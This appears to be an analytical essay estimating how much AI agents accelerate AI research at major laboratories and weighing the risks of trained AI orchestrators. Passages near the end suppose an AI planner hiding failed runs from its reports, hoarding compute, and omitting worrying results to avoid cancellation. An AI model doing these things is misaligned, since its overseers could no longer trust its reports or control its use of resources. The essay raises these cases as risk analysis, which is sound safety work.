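None of this means that researchers work 5.7 times faster. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means the remaining 60 percent with agents could do about as much as the full team without them, a labour uplift of about 1.7x. That figure is very rough, because the question was hypothetical and smaller teams also spend less time coordinating. Still, the survey suggests that much of the agents' running time adds little that researchers value, and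 some of the people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop".

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With these rates, the midpoint of each range, and the same invented values for the other terms, the task-length formula gives a March speedup of 2.8x for the shorter tasks and 2.0x for the longer ones. The October speedups are 5.5x and 5.3x. A researcher would have done better with shorter tasks in March, but by October the length hardly mattered. This calculation counts every task in which someone stepped in as a failure, so it understates how useful agents are.

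According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour spent finding a bug, which have very different effects on how many agents one person can handle.

The success rates have several weaknesses. In the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. OpenAI changed its method before November. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents, so part of the improvement may come from their choices rather than from better agents. Estimates of how long a task would take a person are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that when METR tested a similar method, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. With errors that large, a task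 in the longer range could take a person two hours or 16.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing code for running finished models. A person could have several agents watch runs and rarely be interrupted, but would often have to sort out failures if several agents were writing that code.

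Agents have shortened the queues for human technical support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell, apparently because agents now answer many such questions.

Planning has stayed mostly with people. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced between January and August by type of work and found that high-level planning remained a minimal share, even though every type had grown. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent might write 10,000 words of code and one sentence recommending which experiment to run next, and the sentence could matter more. Time would be a better measure, particularly how long people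 spend on a decision before and after they see an agent's recommendation.

### When instructions grow with the work

The task-length formula assumes that instructions take the same time however long the task is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes the opposite assumption. It treats a task as a series of small decisions, some of them new enough that the agent can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify each of those decisions, and also spends time checking output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. All four costs grow in proportion to the task, so

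human effort = (ν + v + c + d) × E

where E is the number of decisions, ν is the share of them that are new, and v, c and d are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing. A task twice as long takes twice as much human effort.

This would remove much of the advantage of long tasks. Suppose that, on top of the time already counted, the person spends three minutes specifying new decisions for every hour of work. Half-hour tasks then give 3.3x instead of 4x, and eight-hour tasks give 8.9x instead of 16x. Less would be lost by keeping tasks short, but only because long tasks would be less useful.

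The paper simulates several agents, and the results depend heavily on novelty. An effort of 1 means the person spends as long as they would without AI.

| Agent | New decisions | Human effort | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.377 | 2.7x |
| Ordinary | 30% | 0.841 | 1.2x |
| Ordinary | 80% | 1.990 | 0.5x |
| Better, and catches most of its own errors | 30% | 0.360 | 2.8x |

When most decisions are new, using the agent takes twice as long as working alone, because the person has to specify nearly everything and then fix what goes wrong. The better agent cuts human effort by more than half at the same level of novelty. Of the 0.36 that remains, 0.30 is specification, which better checking can't reduce. The paper acknowledges that the simulations only work out what follows from the assumptions. They don't test whether real research is like this.

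The paper's strongest claim is that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until an agent can do the whole thing, with no intermediate stage. This follows from treating decisions as roughly independent. In real projects, one instruction often settles many decisions. For example, "use the same settings as last month's run" can settle 50 of them. The paper says that such links between decisions, or an agent that learns during a task, could break the proportionality, and that learning is more likely to do so.

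Even if effort stays proportional, the proportion can become very small. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep each stretch of work at least 80 percent reliable, someone must check it every 22 steps. By the formula in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs a check only every 223 steps, although the paper argues that this interval grows only slowly as agents improve. If errors keep falling at that rate, checking for them is unlikely to take up most of people's time, and deciding what the work is for may take longer.

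The paper also considers teams of people who each direct agents. When each person produces more, colleagues have more to read and fit together. In the paper's example, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to about 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive, and the project takes 55 units of time instead of 100. With all 100 people and the same agents, the formula gives 155 units, which is slower than having no agents. That result depends on invented numbers for how much coordination slows the work, and on everyone having to keep up with everyone else's work. A laboratory whose teams work on separate questions could make use of far more people.

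### How much checking actually gets done

All of these calculations assume that people review as carefully when they are busy as when they are idle, so too much work in the queue leads to delay. Real reviewers can avoid the delay by reading faster and approving results they haven't understood.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these two outcomes. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so approving a result without understanding it would not count. Oversight demand is how much oversight a laboratory needs, and oversight capacity is how much it could provide with its people, expertise and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between how much it needs and how much it achieves. This gap can be large even in a laboratory with plenty of capacity, if managers decide that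 careful review costs too much.

Automation affects both the demand for human planning and review and people's capacity to do it. Agents produce more work to review, and if AI progress speeds up, each decision may have larger consequences. But agents also free people from routine work, leave detailed logs and can help with the checking. The outcome depends partly on how researchers use the time they save, because starting more projects raises demand again. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. In the task-length formula, this would either raise b or, more worryingly, lower it because reviewers no longer see anything to question.

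OpenAI's figures give a rough upper limit on the attention its agents get. If a researcher spent the whole day supervising, 3.1 agent-workdays would leave about 19 minutes for each hour an agent ran, and 5.7 would leave under 11 minutes. The amount of agent work per person grew quickly in about two months, though the two measurements may not be fully comparable. Agents that make fewer mistakes need less attention, but unassisted success on the longer tasks was still only 35 percent in October.

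Laboratories sometimes miss errors even in work they publish for everyone to check. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and that it revised 14 others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check, and outside readers could look at the manuscripts at once. A mistaken conclusion about a training recipe might stay inside the laboratory and influence months of later experiments.

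Chan and colleagues recommend measuring how researchers divide their time. A laboratory that recorded the minutes spent on instructions and review, along with the length of each task, could replace the invented values of a and b with measured ones. It could also find out whether specification takes a fixed time per task or, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes, grows with the work. To learn what reviewers miss, it would have to recheck work they had already approved. Chan and colleagues expect such retrospectives to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

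## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

When engineers write eight times as much code, AI improves less than eight times as fast. The code has to help researchers finish more research, the research has to produce better algorithms, and the algorithms have to make models more capable. Each step also depends on something that AI may not have sped up, so the gain shrinks along the way. This table shows the gain at each step for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

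| Step | Speedup | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8x | How useful the extra code is |
| Researchers' work as a whole | 2.8x | The half of their time that once went to other work |
| Better algorithms | 1.8x | Computing power for experiments |
| More capable models | 1.4x | The size of training runs |

The second and third figures are Kwa's, and the third uses a formula from Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The last figure assumes that half of the past growth in capabilities came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, which keep growing at the old rate. Capabilities then improve (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.4 times as fast as before. These conversions are all rough, and evidence from later in 2026 points to a larger overall speedup.

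### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. The company says the eightfold increase in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

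Speed on a single task can be even more misleading. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

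In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a 4x uplift would help Anthropic as much as having technical staff who used no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

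There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. By October, Anthropic employees put their speedup at about 12x on average, but they did so by reacting with emoji to informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

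The gain shrinks between code and research partly because people still have to read the code. Anthropic says human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and cites Amdahl's law. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### From code to labour uplift

Kwa tried to estimate labour uplift without asking people how productive they felt. His method relies on Anthropic having reported how much code people produced, rather than how fast they wrote it. If code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding, so they need an enormous increase in speed to produce eight times as much code. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, and a smaller increase in speed is enough. Assuming that coding originally took half of their time, Kwa gets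 nearly the same uplift in both cases.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If coding can't substitute for any of the work that has to accompany it, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would have at most twice as much time for that other work. An eightfold increase therefore implies some substitution, as long as the extra code is as useful as the old code.

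The extra code written with AI may well be less useful. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. But the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

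More recent code counts are much higher but harder to interpret. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reports from a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 6.7x for a 45x increase. But this estimate is sensitive to the elasticity, whereas estimates for increases near 8x happened not to be. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 3.7x, and an elasticity of 2 gives 12x. The 3.7x estimate would also require people to write code about 550 times faster, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that much of the new code has little value, or that the two counts measure somewhat different things.

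### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), starts with how fast Anthropic's models are improving rather than how fast its researchers work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

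The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the released models could have mistaken the change for a single jump.

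The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other choices, such as the assumed distribution of difficulty across benchmark tasks, produces the wider range of 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The increase may also look large because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025.

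METR gives two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower, at 1.4x, when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which could make the comparison misleading.

Most of the team concluded from these scores and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

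METR's subjective guess was that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

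Readers can't check much of this reasoning because some of the evidence was redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers, though METR could still share its main conclusions. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have shown what happened between the speedup in researchers' work and any speedup in AI progress.

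The redactions also cover details of the bottlenecks, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to the view that experiments or human review will soon stop mattering. However, it is a forecast about one company, which can buy more chips and give its agents longer tasks whenever either becomes a problem.

### Working back from progress to labour

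Cotra asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Her answer is about 4x to 9x at first, and perhaps 10x now.

She begins with training compute. Larger training runs would have improved the models anyway, so better algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of past growth in capabilities that came from algorithms. For capabilities to improve G times as fast, while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve

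1 + (G − 1)/s

times as fast. For a doubling, that is 3x if algorithms provided half of past growth, and 2.5x if they provided two-thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5x to 3x, then widens the range to 2x to 3x because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She next assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power grows no faster than before, the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so a speedup of 2x to 3x requires an uplift of 4x to 9x. Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight, which lowers the uplift needed for a 3x speedup from 9x to 7.4x.

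Because of the squaring, small differences in METR's estimate lead to very different conclusions about researchers. This table applies Cotra's method to several values, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Speedup in capabilities | Labour uplift if algorithms were half of past growth | Labour uplift if they were two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.6x | 2.1x |
| 1.4x | 3.2x | 2.6x |
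| 2x | 9x | 6.3x |
| 3x | 25x | 16x |

METR's alternative estimate of 1.4x would therefore require roughly the uplift that Kwa inferred from code in the second quarter. A doubling would require two or three times that uplift. If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, a doubling would require an uplift of about 5x to 7x.

To get from there to 10x, Cotra assumes that improvements become harder to find. A laboratory that moves twice as fast uses up two years' worth of the easier improvements in one year. Before AI contributed much, hiring and extra computing power grew fast enough to keep progress steady. Anthropic can't hire people twice as fast indefinitely, so AI has to make up a growing difference to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses at the size of this adjustment and says the true uplift could be much lower or higher than 10x.

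She finds it notable that the result is close to the 12x that employees reported. The match is weak evidence, because the polls were very informal and the calculation could have produced almost any figure from 2x to 25x. The 6.7x from the latest code count is slightly better evidence because it doesn't depend on how fast people think they work, but it relies on another Cobb-Douglas assumption and counts all code as equally useful.

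### Computing power for experiments

The calculation also depends on how much computing power researchers have for testing their ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more computing power, since they have more ideas to test. In Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory that tripled its computing power would need a labour uplift of only 3x, instead of 7.4x, to triple algorithmic progress.

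This would also reduce the share of the acceleration due to AI. If METR's 80 percent is divided according to the weights in the formula, AI accounts for 44 percent and the additional computing power for 36 percent. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that doesn't show how much compute went to experiments. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If Anthropic could not get the chips, or could get them only by serving fewer customers, AI's share would be larger.

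Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), published on a site where an AI model writes the articles, reports that one of METR's interviewees said they were limited by ideas and computing power but "no longer bottlenecked on code". One would expect this in a laboratory where coding has become very fast but training runs still take as long as before.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead thinks that additional labour has doubled progress, while computing power grew no faster than before. That would contradict the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments. It would not rule out a later shortage of experiments, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He and Tadepalli can't both be fully right, because they disagree about whether growth in computing power for experiments also sped up. Anthropic could settle the matter by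 publishing how much computing power it used for research each month.

### Two models that agree today

To see why this disagreement matters, suppose that a 10x labour uplift has given a 2x progress speedup, with no extra computing power. We can fit Amdahl's law to this by finding the serial fraction f for which

f + (1 − f)/10 = 1/2

The answer is 44 percent, so progress can never be more than 2.25 times as fast, however productive the researchers become. A Cobb-Douglas model fits the same observation if each doubling of the labour uplift speeds up progress by 23 percent, and in that model the speed of progress has no upper limit.

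The third model in this table uses an elasticity of 2.58 between labour and computing power, the higher of the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained from companies' spending.

| Labour uplift | Amdahl's law | Cobb-Douglas | Elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 30x | 2.2x | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| 100x | 2.2x | 4x | 8.5x |
| Unlimited | 2.25x | No limit | No limit |

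With computing power held fixed, Amdahl's law gives the same results as an elasticity of one half. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate was close to zero. If that estimate is right, a laboratory that already had the right balance of people and chips would gain nothing from more labour, so it could not have reached 2x this way.

Data from earlier years could in principle distinguish the models, since they predict different speedups at 4x. But the difference between 1.4x and 1.7x is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

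For simplicity, the example treats AI progress as a single project with a fixed amount of computing power. It links labour directly to capabilities and leaves out the separate contributions of training runs and experiments, which in reality both keep growing. Kwa notes that Anthropic's computing power is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's formula raises research input by about 1.6x a year even if researchers get no faster. A ceiling of 2.25x would limit how much labour can add, but progress could still speed up as the company acquired more chips.

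We can't tell from Whitfill and Wu's estimates which column to use. The higher estimate relies on better data, but it changes completely once they account for the size of companies' largest AI models, which should not happen if the simpler model is right. The lower estimate accounts for that size, but they assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changed in their data. They warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong.

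They also work out what each answer would mean once AI can replace human researchers completely. If the elasticity is below one, a fixed supply of chips prevents runaway progress unless improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, and they consider that fairly implausible. If it is above one, runaway progress is at least plausible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill wrote with eight other economists, describes the whole chain as a loop in which more capable models help produce better algorithms, which produce more capable models. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain part is how much an increase in capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power, and the chance that AI might become good at tasks that don't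 help research. They find none of these reasons overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numerical estimates are a loose first draft, and the paper lists data that companies could publish to improve them.

### A laboratory that reported no speedup

Google DeepMind gave a very different account from Anthropic's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October the company had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

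*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview published in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. METR's note points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in building better AI, while others mean a self-sustaining acceleration. AI could be doing much of Google DeepMind's work while progress stays steady, if improvements are also becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report. Either way, the company's experience shows that a laboratory can automate most of its coding without a visible effect on its models' scores.

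### What this says about short tasks

None of these figures measures decomposed automation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use agents that can carry out long tasks. Anthropic's agents can work for hours and delegate to other agents. A laboratory that split all of its research into short, separately checked tasks would probably have a lower labour uplift, but none of the companies has published a test of this.

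If progress at Anthropic has really doubled, then research can speed up a great deal while people still do most of the planning. Anthropic says its employees are still better than AI at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs of this.

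AI is getting better at some of these decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A laboratory that handed every decision to AI would therefore improve some and worsen others, and researchers don't know in advance which of their choices are mistakes.

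Because the gains shrink, losing labour uplift also slows progress less than the size of the loss suggests. If short tasks cut the uplift from 10x to 5x, the progress speedup in the models above falls from 2x to 1.8x under Amdahl's law and to 1.6x under Cobb-Douglas. After a year, the laboratory would be one to two months behind a competitor that had kept the full uplift.

A laboratory with human planners could fall much further behind if its researchers' work stayed at a 10x speedup while a trained orchestrator gave another laboratory 100x. Under Amdahl's law, it would still be only about a month behind after a year, because experiments would limit both laboratories. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would be six months behind. The more that progress depends on experiments, the less a laboratory loses by keeping human planners.

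## Why a laboratory might hand orchestration to a trained system

The prospect of falling six months behind its rivals in a year would give a laboratory a strong reason to let an AI system do the planning. The argument that laboratories will do this, and lose the safety benefits of short tasks as a result, has four premises:

1. Human planning and review limit how fast research goes.
2. An AI orchestrator would remove much of that limit.
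3. The best AI orchestrators come from long-horizon training.
4. Competition rewards the faster laboratory.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, if a model trained only on short tasks could plan well enough, a laboratory could automate its planning and still avoid long-horizon training.

### What an AI orchestrator would speed up

Human planning limits some projects. In the 100-hour project, once coding is 20 times faster, an AI that planned and reviewed instantly would nearly halve the remaining time.

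An AI orchestrator would also work at night and on weekends. Suppose results arrive at random times, but people read them only during five eight-hour working days. A week then has four 16-hour nights and a 64-hour weekend, so the average result waits (4 × 16² + 64²)/(2 × 168), or about 15 hours, to be read. If the person then takes an hour to decide what to do next, an AI orchestrator could save an average of about 16 hours per round of experiments.

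An AI orchestrator doesn't shorten the experiments, and thinking faster doesn't reduce a project's serial depth. It also has to make good decisions. Suppose a good decision moves the project forward by one round and a bad one wastes the round. If each run takes R hours, the AI saves time only if the fraction of its decisions that are good is at least R/(R + 16) of the person's.

| Length of each run | Speedup if the AI decides instantly and as well as a person | Rate of good decisions needed to break even, relative to a person |
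|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.3x | 43% |
| 3 days | 1.2x | 82% |
| 30 days | 1.02x | 98% |

With 12-hour runs, the AI can be wrong much more often than a person and still finish sooner. With month-long runs, it has to be almost as good as the person, and even then it saves very little time. A laboratory that cared only about speed would therefore automate decisions about small runs long before decisions about large ones. However, an AI with better judgement than the laboratory's researchers could save months by avoiding large runs that would fail.

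### Four ways to arrange the planning

People use "AI orchestration" for several arrangements that involve very different training.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next step | What the AI's training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans | A person | Short tasks |
| An AI proposes and a person approves | A person, using the AI's suggestions | Short tasks, which may include making proposals that reviewers like |
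| A model trained on short tasks is prompted to plan | The AI | Short tasks |
| A model is trained on project outcomes | The AI | The result of the whole project |

If a trained system proposes each step and a person approves it, the laboratory saves the time a person would spend thinking of the step, but results still have to wait for the person. Making a proposal can itself be a short task, as long as the reviewer's score is final.

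Prompting a short-task model to plan would save more time. The laboratory gives the model the project's goal, budget and notes, asks what to do next, and carries out the answer without waiting for a person to approve it. Asking for a six-month plan doesn't change the model's weights, so it adds no training pressure towards long-term goals. But skipping approval removes the person who might have noticed a bad step. The laboratory also has to know how the model was trained, which may be difficult to find out if another company made it.

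Training on project outcomes is the only option that clearly brings back the long-horizon training that decomposed automation was meant to avoid, but a laboratory could also start such training by accident. Suppose a prompted planner leaves failed runs out of its reports, and people find out three months later. The obvious fix is to train the model on the incident as an example of what not to do. The model might learn to report its failures, or it might learn to hide only those that people won't discover, since training never penalises them. Because the penalty depends on what people find out months after the action, the laboratory has started long-horizon training without deciding to reward whole projects.

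### Credit for a long chain of decisions

A system that learns from a project's final result faces the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training makes each decision more or less likely in proportion to a weight:

short-task training: weight = r − b

project training: weight = R − b

Here r is the score for the task that included the decision, R is the score for the whole project, and b is the average score for work of that kind. A decision becomes more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

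Suppose that on day three an orchestrator reserves twice as many chips as it needs. A reviewer gives that day's work a low score because of the waste, so short-task training makes hoarding chips less likely. In week five, the spare chips allow one more large run and the project beats its target, so project training makes hoarding more likely. Project training could also reinforce leaving a worrying result out of a progress report, if the omission kept managers from cancelling a project that later did well.

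Project training reinforces every decision in a successful project, including the useless ones. Over many projects, the reinforcement of useless decisions roughly cancels out because they are just as common in failures. Decisions that raised the final score stay reinforced, whether or not they were honest. Long-horizon training can therefore teach a system foresight, but it can also teach it to acquire resources and manage what its supervisors know.

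Averaging out the effects of the other decisions takes a lot of data. Suppose a project consists of 100 independent decisions, each equally likely to be good, which adds one point to the final score, or bad, which subtracts one. Making one decision well rather than badly raises the score by two points, but the other 99 give it a standard deviation of about ten. Trainers would need about 400 finished projects for the two-point difference to equal two standard errors. If someone could score each decision separately, one score would be enough to tell whether a decision was good.

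Learning from short tasks is therefore safer and takes fewer resources, as long as a reviewer can recognise a good decision when it is made. Otherwise, project training has the advantage.

### How developers train orchestrators

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot's technical report on its model of the same name, describes a trained orchestrator that divides a job among sub-agents working at the same time. The sub-agents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. Moonshot kept the sub-agents fixed because of the credit assignment problem, which arises because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. With the sub-agents fixed, Moonshot only has to determine which of the orchestrator's decisions helped.

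The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents started) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because early in training it tends to do everything itself, and training then never tests whether dividing the work would help. But this reward also encourages it to start many sub-agents that do nothing useful, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

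Moonshot also limits how long a job may take, measured in what it calls critical steps. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose an orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 4, 6 and 20 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The job has 32 total steps but 22 critical steps. Adding ten more sub-agents with five steps each would not change the critical count. Splitting the 20-step subtask into halves that can run at the same time would lower it to 12.

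Training measures the length of the critical path in steps, so the orchestrator learns to shorten the part of the work that determines when the job ends. On searches across many sources, the trained system finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It also raised the score for the accuracy and completeness of the items found from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. But a step counts the same whether it takes a second or a month. A research laboratory would have to count hours instead, or the orchestrator would treat a large training run as taking no longer than opening a file.

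Sakana AI, a Japanese company, trained a much smaller orchestrator, described in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025). The Conductor is a seven-billion-parameter model trained to direct larger ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a model to carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that model may see. During training, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if a program can't read the plan.

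After training on only 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, the Conductor began using some models to plan and others to check answers. It averaged 77.3 percent across seven sets of test questions, compared with 74.8 percent for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed.

Neither the Conductor nor Kimi K2.5 learned from the outcome of a research project that ran for months. The Conductor learns from outcomes that arrive after at most five steps. Kimi K2.5 is closer to long-horizon training, since its swarm can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps with up to 100 sub-agents, according to its developer. But it was trained on tasks such as searches, document analysis and file downloads, which produce results quickly.

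Repeating either method with such projects would take a great deal of people's time and computing power. The Conductor's training had 200 rounds with 256 samples each, or at least 51,200 plans. The training algorithm compares several plans for the same problem, so a laboratory would have to run each research project several times with different plans. If each run took a month, trying even a thousandth as many plans would take about 51 project-months.

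There is little public information about newer systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one industrial developer, Moonshot, that had publicly said it trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey reports that the next version of Moonshot's system, Kimi K2.6, could use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. OpenAI sells software for running agents in parallel but, according to the survey, has not published a training objective for teams of agents.

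AI companies are already handing larger pieces of work to their models, however those models were trained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training from a fairly loose prompt. OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that the models' 81-page safety document doesn't mention the post-training, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the researchers gave.

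### Whether AI can direct research

An orchestrator has to choose good directions, recognise when one has failed, and judge whether a result is real. Some evidence suggests that AI is quickly getting better at this. In 129 research moments where a person had gone wrong, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the person's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time five months later. Using only moments where the person had gone wrong makes both models look better, but it doesn't explain the improvement between them.

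Anthropic has also let agents direct a whole project. The question was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst plausible result is that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and the best is that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The measure of success was the share of this gap that a method recovers:

(score with the method − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

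Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score from training on correct answers. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

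However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The experiment is good evidence that AI can orchestrate research towards a fixed score. It provides little evidence about whether AI can choose what to score, which matters because a method that scores well may not transfer cleanly to the models a laboratory sells.

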